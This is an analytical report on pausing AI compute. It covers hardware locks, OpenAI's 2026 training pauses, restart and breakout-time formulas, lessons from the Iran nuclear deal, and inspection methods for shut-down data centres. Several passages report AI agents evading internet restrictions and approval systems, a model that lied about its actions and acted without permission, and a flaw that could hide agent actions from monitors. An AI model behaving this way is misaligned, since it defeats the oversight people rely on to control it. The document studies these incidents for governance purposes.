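A lock could give a long restart time without anyone having to take the site apart. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above a set amount of computing. Chip tracking and export controls would support it, but four of its mechanisms act on the machines themselves:

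- A compute cap would limit how many calculations the hardware can perform.
- Offline licensing would let chips run only while they hold a valid licence, which somebody could deliver without connecting them to the internet.
- Model locking would restrict where or how a model can run.
- Fixed clusters would let chips exchange data quickly only within a set group, so that an owner could not join many groups into one large machine.

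Licensed chips stop working when their licence expires, so nobody has to agree to switch them off. To make the restart time known, the parties could add a waiting period. For example, a chip could accept a new licence only thirty days after its owner requested one, with a copy of the request sent to the other government. The hardware would then enforce the delay, which staff could otherwise shorten by working faster, and the other government would see the restart begin.

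The limits need to be set carefully. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two that often appear in regulatory proposals, an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and a speed threshold of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If an owner disabled its cap and inspectors noticed a day later, most of a forbidden run could already be complete. Training methods also improve, so the same number of calculations produces a stronger model each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits.

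Much of this hardware doesn't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that need modified chips, are not ready to deploy. Industry has some interest of its own in developing them. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters because today's safety software is built on the assumption that people can always pull the plug. Ho was worried about devious models, whereas a lock under a treaty has to withstand the owner, which may have skilled engineers and months of unsupervised access to the machine. If B's engineers can break the lock in a week, B's restart time is a week, even if the licence sets a thirty-day waiting period.

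### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026. These pauses are the closest real examples of pausing AI capacity, but all of them were shallow, because the company stopped jobs in software and kept its chips and staff ready.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

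On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the model's weights based on the results. At the time of the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still paused, but smaller runs were going ahead. Many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with possibly critical hacking abilities, were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

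The August pause therefore lasted two weeks for one category of work and longer for others, and some work never stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

The September pause was broader. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false, and otherwise had to pause the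 run immediately (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). But the run failed to stop automatically, people were unsure whether it should have stopped, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the company's two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and make more attempts to break its own defences. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

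The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began by OpenAI's count. That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so some work may have stopped for less than 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The 11 days include this work, so the restart itself may have taken only hours.

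OpenAI described the restart publicly on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then, training had been running again for 22 days, twice the length of the pause. A rival that depended on that announcement would have had no warning of the restart.

The company has since made stopping faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the number still has permission. To stop a job, Control Room withdraws that permission. The withdrawal can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software reuses Control Room's recent answers to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room goes down, the software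 refuses all requests. OpenAI's public products have separate systems for taking models offline.

After a job loses permission, its program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from a model. That should stop reinforcement learning, which depends on such output, but presumably not the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text. The 35 seconds also don't include the time a person or a monitoring system takes to decide to stop the job, which was the slow part in September. Nor does a switch that works in seconds make the return slow, since the company can probably give a new job permission just as quickly.

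Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI supplied the dates, and it had published no independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it had used the system (CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*). Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, got some access for a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Power readings would not have helped outsiders much either, because customer services and permitted research could have kept the chips busy.

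By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These reviews lengthen a restart, but a rival could hardly rely on them, because OpenAI runs them and could presumably shorten them in an emergency, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

### Why a finished model returns sooner

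The restart times in the table are for machines, and an owner that restarts its machines may not have a useful model yet. Suppose a site that takes two days to restart holds one finished model and one training run with forty days left. Both have a restart time of two days, because by then the finished model can serve users and training is back at full speed. But the new model will not be complete until day 42, and its makers will then want to test it. A rival worried about what the new model can do therefore has forty more days after the restart before training finishes.

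Those forty days are not entirely safe, since a checkpoint from late in a run may already be quite capable. The gap also shrinks as a run nears its end. This gives an owner that expects a pause a reason to finish its current run first, and a rival a reason to ask how far along that run is.

OpenAI's decisions show how much an owner can keep while pausing deployment. When a new model built for long tasks found ways around its approval system, OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model and rebuilt the safeguards, but kept the weights. Later the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too often dishonest about its actions and went ahead without permission. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to start new training runs from the same base model, the version from before the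 later rounds of reinforcement learning. If it had deleted only the final version, it would have needed to repeat only those later rounds.

A pause agreement should state separate restart times for training and deployment, because different measures slow each of them. Locking up the weights delays deployment but leaves the chips free to train another model. Removing the links between large groups of chips delays large training runs but has little effect on deployment, because a large run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a small group. Removing the links could therefore suit countries that want to keep their AI services but give up new frontier models. The distinction is weaker for reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model on separate tasks, which loosely connected groups of chips can share.

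### The fastest substitute

The owner may be able to replace a slow component instead of waiting for it. Suppose B has sealed its chips in storage and needs 45 days to refit them. It has also locked its weights with a key that takes 30 days to obtain. B can do both jobs at the same time, so it declares a restart time of 45 days.

Suppose B can rent equivalent chips in five days, in a building that already has power. It no longer has to wait for the storage seals, so its restart time falls to the 30 days it needs for the key. If an engineer has also kept a copy of the weights that takes a day to retrieve, B can restart in five days. Without the rented chips, the copy would not shorten the restart time, because B would still have to wait 45 days for its own chips.

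In general, if a restart needs several components and the owner can work on all of them at once, its restart time is

R = maxᵢ (minⱼ tᵢⱼ)

where tᵢⱼ is the time needed to obtain component i by route j. For each component, one takes the fastest route available, and the slowest of these results is the restart time. If some jobs can't begin until others have finished, their times have to be added. The mistake to avoid is using the route that the owner has declared when a faster one exists.

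An imperfect substitute could still let B do some of the work. B might rent a tenth of the chips it had before, which would be too few for a large training run but enough to run a finished model that does research. It might use an older model instead of the locked one. It could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. Axios reports American fears that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the frontier. A declared restart time should therefore come with a list of the substitutes the parties considered and the level of work each could support.

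A finished model is the hardest component to slow down. Inspectors can count chips, but a terabyte of weights fits on a single ordinary drive. Locking the weights delays a restart only if the lock covers every copy or if chips that can run them are slow to obtain. For a pause in deployment, slowing the chips is probably safer, although it also makes hidden chips more important.

### Timing a trial restart

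The parties could test a declared restart time by having the owner restart the site while the other side watches. They would first have to agree on what counts as a restart, such as 90 percent of the site's chips running a standard training job for a full day. The other side would choose the date at short notice, so that the staff could not lay out tools and spare parts in advance.

Timing would start with the order to resume. Observers would record when power, cooling and the network each came back, and when useful computing first resumed. The standard job should produce nothing of value, or each trial would advance the owner's AI. Afterwards the staff would shut the site down and the inspectors would seal it again.

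A trial like this still gives only an upper limit. To find a lower limit, the visitors could have their own engineers restart a similar site at home as fast as possible. If the engineers took twelve days, the visitors should not believe that their rival needs thirty unless it can point to a physical difference. Each side could also appoint a team to look for shortcuts in the other's procedure. OpenAI's tests in September are an encouraging precedent, since agents trying to escape from its systems found flaws the company hadn't known about.

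Restarting one hall of a large site is cheaper than restarting all of it, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose ten halls share a cooling plant that takes six days to restart, after which a crew needs two days for each hall. A trial with a single hall would take eight days. Restarting the whole site would take 26 days with one crew, but only eight with ten crews working at the same time. Inspectors therefore need to know how many trained people the owner could bring in, including people who now work elsewhere.

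Trials also have drawbacks for the side that asks for them. Each one gives the rival's staff practice. During a trial, the site is partly running, and its owner could refuse to switch it off again. The parties could limit that danger by testing one site at a time and letting the other side prepare a matching site.

Deep pauses are difficult to test this way. Refitting 100,000 stored chips could take months, and the owner would then have a working data centre that it had to take apart again. The parties could time the refitting of a few racks and count the available crews, but they would be relying mostly on an argument about how fast people can physically move and connect that much equipment. That argument may still be more convincing than a full trial of a shallow pause, where the restart time depends mainly on how much the owner chooses to hurry.

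## Calculating the warning that a restart time gives

In the example of A and B, A ordered its own restart as soon as it noticed B's. Real governments would also need time to decide. Two formulas include this time and give the length of the violator's lead and the notice the other side gets. They are simple illustrations, and the numbers of days in the cases below are invented.

### Two formulas

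Count the days from the violator's order to restart. Its capacity runs once its restart time has passed. The responder gets evidence it accepts after the detection delay, gives its own order after the decision delay, and then has to wait out its own restart time. The head start is the gap between the two dates:

Head start = detection delay + decision delay + responder's restart time − violator's restart time

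The responder also wants to find out before the violator's machines do any useful work. Whether it does depends on only two of these times:

Warning before anything runs = violator's restart time − detection delay

If the result is negative, the violator's capacity runs undetected for that many days. The four cases below assume a detection delay of ten days and a decision delay of five.

| Violator's restart time | Responder's restart time | Violator's capacity runs | Responder's capacity runs | Head start | Warning |
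|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Day 30 | Day 45 | 15 days | 20 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | Day 1 | Day 16 | 15 days | None, and 9 days unseen |
| 30 days | 60 days | Day 30 | Day 75 | 45 days | 20 days |
| 10 days, declared as 30 | 30 days | Day 10 | Day 45 | 35 days | 0 days |

The head start is 15 days whether both sides need 30 days to restart or one, because equal delays cancel out. But a longer restart time lets the responder prevent more. If both sides need 30 days, the responder makes its decision on day 15, when the violator's machines are still 15 days from running. It can demand an explanation or threaten sanctions, and if the violator backs down before the machines start, nothing forbidden will have run. If both need one day, the violator has already used its machines for 14 days by the time the responder decides, and switching them off again would not undo the research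 done in that time. To shorten the head start, the parties have to detect violations or make decisions faster.

Unequal restart times help the faster side at the slower side's expense. Suppose one side needs 30 days to restart, the other needs 60, and each takes 15 days to detect a violation and decide to respond. If the faster side cheats, it gets a 45-day head start. If the slower side cheats, the faster side's capacity is running on day 45, 15 days before the violator's. The two head starts, 45 days and minus 15, add up to 30 days, which is twice the time spent detecting and deciding. That sum stays the same whatever the two restart times are, as long as both sides detect and decide equally fast. The slower side therefore has little to gain from restarting secretly and a lot to fear from the other side doing so, and it may be tempted to restart on thin evidence.

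In the last case, the responder expected 20 days of warning and got none. Every day that a violator secretly cuts from its restart time adds a day to its head start and removes a day of warning. An extra day of detection delay has the same effect.

The formulas are too simple because they treat capacity as fully off until a certain date and fully on afterwards. If a site takes 30 days to restart and the restart is detected after ten, the calculation for the whole site gives 20 days of warning. But if a tenth of the site's chips are running after two days, that tenth would run undetected for eight days. The parties should repeat the calculation for each level of capacity that worries them.

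### When a response comes in time

A head start matters only if the violator can turn it into a decisive gain, so a response comes in time if

detection delay + decision delay + responder's restart time < violator's time to a decisive gain

The time on the right also starts with the first forbidden step, so it includes the violator's own restart time. Subtracting that restart time from both sides simplifies the test, which then requires that the head start be shorter than the running time the violator needs for a decisive gain. If the violator needs 60 days of running, all four cases in the table pass. If it needs only 20 days, the two cases with equal restart times pass and the other two fail.

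The test also gives the response window. Suppose the violator needs 30 days to restart and another 60 to reach a decisive gain, for a total of 90. A responder that takes five days to decide and 30 to restart needs evidence of the violation by day 55. If the violator needs only 20 days of running to reach a decisive gain, the deadline is day 15. If, in that second case, the responder needs 60 days to restart instead of 30, it would have to learn of the violation 15 days before it began, which no monitoring system could achieve. The window also shrinks as data centres grow, because a larger site does more computing per day.

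Restarting in time may still not be enough. The responder will be behind by the length of the head start, and the gap could widen if AI is already speeding up the violator's research. A government might prefer to respond with sanctions or an attack on the site, in which case the test uses the time those measures need instead of the responder's restart time. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had to calculate warning time this way because they were planning for a diplomatic or military response.

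### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In the talks with Iran, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. Before the deal, breakout time was two to three months, according to a US official's statement published by the United States Institute of Peace. The official promised that the deal would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

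The negotiators could calculate this time because engineers can measure how much work enrichment takes. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, set out the arithmetic in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did between 0.75 and one unit a year. The 9,000 that were running could therefore make that much in six to seven months. Iran could cut that to three months by starting with its stock of partly enriched uranium.

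The deal therefore limited both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stock. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that the limits of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas together gave a breakout time of more than a year. By Heinonen's arithmetic, 5,060 centrifuges starting from natural uranium would need just under 12 months at their best performance and nearly 16 at their worst, and somewhat less with the permitted stock. Whether the breakout time was a full year therefore depended partly on how well the centrifuges worked. Heinonen had calculated seven to eight months for an earlier version of the deal with 6,500 centrifuges, and he wanted to know what assumptions Washington was using.

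The target also depended on machines that weren't running. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the US calculation assumed Iran would bring no more centrifuges into operation for a year after throwing out the inspectors. Yet the White House was proposing to disconnect and store the surplus machines, and Iran refused to destroy any. Heinonen's figures suggest that Iran would need about nine months with 6,500 centrifuges, but just over five months in total if it reconnected another 11,500 after the first three. A limit on running AI chips would have the same weakness if the owner could quickly reconnect idle ones.

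The United States thought a year was long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to another paper from the Washington Institute. Heinonen divided the time into detection and action. If Iran did not hide a violation, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, the inspectors would probably depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. That would leave three or four months for a response, which he considered extremely short.

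The Crisis Group, which works on preventing armed conflict, was less worried about cheating at known sites. It argued that inspectors would probably soon notice the amount of activity needed to make enough material for a bomb. It thought the fixation on breakout was distracting people from the greater danger of a "sneak-out" at a secret plant. Heinonen agreed that a secret plant would be the hardest violation to detect. He also described a "creep-out", in which Iran slowly exceeded its limits without any single step that would clearly justify a response.

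The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits in steps. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) judges that these steps were calibrated to create leverage. The breakout time fell, and the US government estimated it at as little as a week in March 2022 and probably less than a week in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

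Iran International's *US Officials* reports that US officials concluded in late 2021 that even a return to the deal would not restore the full year. Iran had by then built more centrifuges and done research the deal prohibited, and it would keep the knowledge it had gained. Heinonen had warned in 2015 that new centrifuge models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the old ones. Similarly, a violator that put its AI chips back into storage would still have any better training methods it had found in the meantime.

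In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors and that the UN later reimposed sanctions. A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and describes the 2015 nuclear deal as defunct.

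Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the 2025 attacks. By November 2026, they still couldn't say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The head of the UN nuclear agency warned in AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) that this is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The agency also didn't know whether Iran was still enriching uranium, so outsiders have little basis for calculating a breakout time.

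The September 2026 proposal for a minimum AI breakout time treats the collapse of the Iran deal as largely a political failure, not a fault in the idea of a breakout target. That seems fair for the American withdrawal in 2018. But later events suggest that responding to one violation can end the inspections that would have given warning of the next. The Business Times notes that military action twice followed findings by the IAEA, and Iran now argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

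### Matching inspections to conversion times

The IAEA's starting point for routine inspections is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary said the time to detect missing material should roughly match its conversion time. It also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use.

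| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds of these, or unused fuel containing them | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel from a reactor | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the factories it needs, practised with dummy parts and tested the rest of the bomb. An equally cautious estimate of an AI restart time would assume trained crews, spare parts on site and a rehearsed procedure.

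Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest conversion time against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He worked out from shipping dates that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less, so a conversion time of seven to ten days seemed reasonable to him. The one-month detection goal puzzled him. With a conversion time of ten days and a detection delay of 30 days, the warning formula gives minus 20 days.

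Cochran also thought that both times were far too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff could not write their report and get it through the board to the Security Council before the state had finished converting the material. If detection takes as long as conversion, no time is left for a decision and a response. In practice, he added, tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. But the agency also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter diversion, since a government that can't predict the next visit can't count on having the whole month.

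The parties to an AI pause could still borrow the idea of setting inspection intervals by how quickly each kind of capacity can return. Jobs that staff can restart in minutes would need continuous monitoring, while monthly visits might be enough for chips that take several months to refit. In the worst case, the violator begins just after a visit, so the detection delay is the whole interval plus the time to check the evidence. Weekly visits and three days of checking would give the ten-day delay in the four cases above. Monthly visits with the same checking time would be too slow for a site that can restart in 30 days, because the inspectors would finish checking the evidence three days after the site was running.

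This assumes that an inspector who visits a restarting site will notice the restart. In its checks of nuclear material accounts, the IAEA counted a 90 percent chance of detection as high and 20 percent as low. If each weekly visit had an independent 20 percent chance of revealing a restart, inspectors would need 11 visits to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. A declared detection delay should therefore come with a probability, since "ten days" could mean the average delay or the time by which detection is nearly certain.

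### A breakout time for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long an AI breakout time needs to be as one of about 400 open research questions. The September 2026 proposal uses its target breakout time of two to three years to decide which AI models to allow. The parties would set the limit at the most capable model from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need that long to reach a dangerous one.

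The breakout time depends on chips as well as models. The proposal suggests that a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The body overseeing the pause could also adjust the limits. If somebody leaked a training method that was 20 percent more efficient, the overseers might order parties to delete the strongest permitted model and lower the model limit to the next strongest. If somebody published the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could recall the copies, so the overseers would reduce the number of chips each party could hold.

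Accelerating progress is one reason for such a long target. Suppose there are five stages of equal progress on the way to a dangerous capability, and each takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If the third stage took 18 months, the fourth will take 12 and the fifth eight. A planner who stops AI development after the third stage and expects the last two to take 18 months each will estimate a breakout time of three years, when it is actually 20 months. If the planner stops development after the fourth stage instead, the breakout time is eight months.

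The proposal warns that the three-year estimate could turn out to be one year. That would require each stage to take a little under half as long as the one before. A threefold margin therefore covers quite strong acceleration, but it may not cover a mistake about how many stages are left. Heinonen could start from the 5,000 units of work needed for a bomb, but AI researchers have no comparable measure of the work remaining before a model can do all AI research by itself.

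Acceleration might also be weaker during a breakout than it is now, because a secret project would probably have fewer chips to test the ideas its models produced. How much this would slow the project depends on how much large experiments contribute to better training methods, which Barnett and Scher also list as an open question. If better methods do depend on large experiments, limiting chips could lengthen the breakout time more than removing one generation of models would.

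The reasoning about error margins supports three years better than two. The proposal's goal is a true breakout time of at least one year, and with the same threefold error, an estimate of two years would leave only eight months. The one-year minimum is admittedly arbitrary, chosen partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. Given the delays in the four cases, a responder that could restart in 30 days would need only 45 days in all, so a year would be ample. A year would be tight if finding the violation at a secret site took six months and the response then depended on negotiations.

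The three-year target could be hard to reach by now. The proposal puts fully automated AI research only one to two years away at the September 2026 pace, so a pause at the current frontier would fall short. Deleting the strongest models would set developers back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the frontier. At the same pace, that would raise the breakout time to 18 to 32 months. Even this range is probably optimistic, since developers could repeat work faster than they did it the first time. Tighter limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

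Lowering the limit later would take time too. The overseers would need to learn of a new training method, agree on how much it mattered and persuade a company or government to delete a valuable model. The breakout time would be below the target until they finished. Each party would also know whose model would be deleted, and the owner would have a strong incentive to argue that the new method made little difference.

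## Checking that declared capacity is off and stays off

The detection delay was an input to the warning calculations. At a declared site, it depends on what inspectors recorded before the shutdown, which instruments they left behind, and how soon they can return when a reading looks wrong. If the whole site must stay off, a restart is fairly easy to notice because any large use of electricity is a violation. Checking is much harder if the owner is allowed to keep serving customers on some of the chips.

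### The declaration and the count

Inspectors first need a record of what is at the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes detailed rules for this. Each country would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the country would move these clusters into facilities open to inspectors and hand over a register of the chips' location, type and number, any serial numbers, and the links between them.

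The country would then update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Inspectors could check what they find on visits against the register, but updates every 90 days would be too slow to reveal a 30-day restart.

Checking a random sample of chips is much faster than counting every chip by hand. If B's site holds 100,000 chips and reading one serial number takes two minutes, 20 inspectors working eight-hour days would need about three weeks to check them all. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of about 95 percent, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. One inspector could check that sample in ten hours. To have the same chance of detecting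 a 0.1 percent shortfall, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips.

The right sample size depends on what A is worried about. A hundred missing chips, or 0.1 percent of the site, are far too few to train a frontier model. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that a finished model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. A sample could therefore be enough for a pause in training, while a pause in deployment may require a full count.

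A chip can also help to identify itself while it has power. It uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a message that others can check, a process called attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that confirms location by timing how quickly the chip answers servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres from the server. This confirms which region the chip is in, but not which building, and only if the key has stayed secret.

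*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) doubts that the security features in current or next-generation chips are robust enough for attestation. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and a competitor's versions of similar technology. For now, attestation is better used to supplement a physical count than to replace it.

Inspectors should also take readings while the site is still running at full load. If it draws much more power than the registered chips could use, the register is probably incomplete. The readings also show what normal operation looks like, which helps inspectors interpret a small rise in temperature later. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of compute among what states can verify today or in the near future.

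### Confirming that the site is off

On the agreed day, B's staff would stop the jobs, shut down the servers and disconnect the chip halls from the main electricity supply. Inspectors would watch, then lock and seal the switches. They would also need to do this for the backup generators and batteries.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) equate ten megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or roughly a kilowatt per chip. If B keeps only a 50-kilowatt supply for lights, alarms and cameras, that supply could power no more than about 50 of B's 100,000 chips, whatever software they ran. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a complete shutdown remains reliable even where other kinds of monitoring leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

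Barnett treats taking chips out of use as a last resort. States that don't trust the monitoring of running chips can power them off or disconnect them and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they then lose all the income from running existing models. In a pause that switches everything off, states have already accepted that loss, so inspectors can use this method, the most dependable one, from the start.

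If a data hall is powered off, the chips inside it are not computing, but B could still have copies of its models or run undeclared sites. Barnett thinks that proving to other states that every copy was gone could be infeasible, even if it were true. Inspectors have to look for undeclared sites in other ways.

Inspections also reveal information that states want to keep secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both, so rivals keep arming even though a deal would be cheaper for each of them. One of their cases was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when its government feared what weapons inspectors might tell its enemies. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI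 Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Inspecting a site exposes fewer secrets when it is off, because no model is running and the inspectors don't need to look at any code or customer data. But they do learn where the site's weak points are, as they would at a warhead storage facility.

Scher and colleagues see some advantage in gathering chips in known places, because the chips are then easier to disable if a country breaks out of the agreement, and knowing that may deter it. This is hard to combine with what the nuclear strategists wanted, which was a rebuilding capacity that would survive an attack. MIRI's draft is meant to stop anybody from building superintelligence, so leaving every party's data centres vulnerable is acceptable under it. That vulnerability is less acceptable in a pause that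 relies on each side's ability to restart after the other does.

### Instruments that would reveal a restart

After inspectors leave, most monitoring has to rely on instruments. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities this way. According to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, it collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has installed more than 23,000 seals.

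The table below compares the main tools for a data centre that is completely off. The times are rough estimates.

| Tool | What it measures | When it would reveal a restart | Likely false alarms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Whatever they can see and ask about | Within hours of the first visible work | Repairs that resemble preparations | Available now |
| Cameras | Movement of people and equipment | Minutes to a day, depending on who checks the pictures | Cleaning and maintenance | Available now |
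| Seals | Whether somebody has opened a switch, door or rack | At once if electronic, otherwise at the next visit | Accidental damage, emergencies | Available now |
| Power meters | Electricity entering each hall | Minutes after the hall gets power | Equipment tests, heating | Ordinary meters available now, but both sides must come to trust them |
| Cooling meters | Heat leaving each hall | Minutes to hours after the chips start | Weather, leaks, pump tests | As for power meters |
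| Grid recordings | Rapid swings in the site's power use | When large-scale training resumes | Other work that keeps many chips in step | In use by grid operators, for a different purpose |
| Network taps | Data crossing the cables | When machines start to communicate | Diagnostic messages | Components on sale, pilots under way |
| Chip attestation | Which chip is answering and, potentially, what it is running | After the chip has power and a connection | Faulty chips or links | Limited versions exist, with doubtful security |

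The tools differ most in how early they detect a restart. If B needs 30 days to restart, its staff may open a sealed switch on the first day, but the chips may not resume training until the thirtieth. A seal could give A nearly 30 days of warning, while a recording of the training would give it none. For a site that is completely off, the simplest tools are mostly the most useful.

Power and cooling meters check each other, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. The heat that the cooling water carries away is

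heat per second = mass of water per second × 4.19 kilojoules × rise in temperature

where 4.19 kilojoules is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. If ten kilograms of water pass through a hall each second and leave it ten degrees warmer, they carry away about 420 kilowatts, the output of roughly 400 chips. When the power meter shows 50 kilowatts and the cooling meters show 420, one of them must be wrong or the hall has another source of power. Either way, somebody needs to go and look.

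Power measurements on the grid can partly show what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that these swings can disturb equipment at nearby power plants. Grid operators already use instruments called phasor measurement units, which detect slow swings well but miss or distort fast ones. Recordings of the complete electrical waveform capture both, but utilities would struggle to send and store the data from continuous recording. A technical report that Jenkins summarises recommends using phasor measurement units and waveform recordings together.

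The report aimed to keep the grid reliable, and a treaty inspector would need to learn more from the same data. A regular rhythm in power use suggests that many chips are working in step, but this can also happen in scientific simulations. The absence of a rhythm proves little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is probably difficult to tell one kind of work from another by power use when the owner is a well-resourced state. At a dark site, inspectors don't have to make that distinction, because any large load is forbidden.

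Attestation is also of little use while a site is shut down. A chip without power can't sign anything, so a missing signature could mean that the chip is off, broken or somewhere else. Attestation is more helpful just before the shutdown and just after a restart, when inspectors want to know whether the chips are the same ones.

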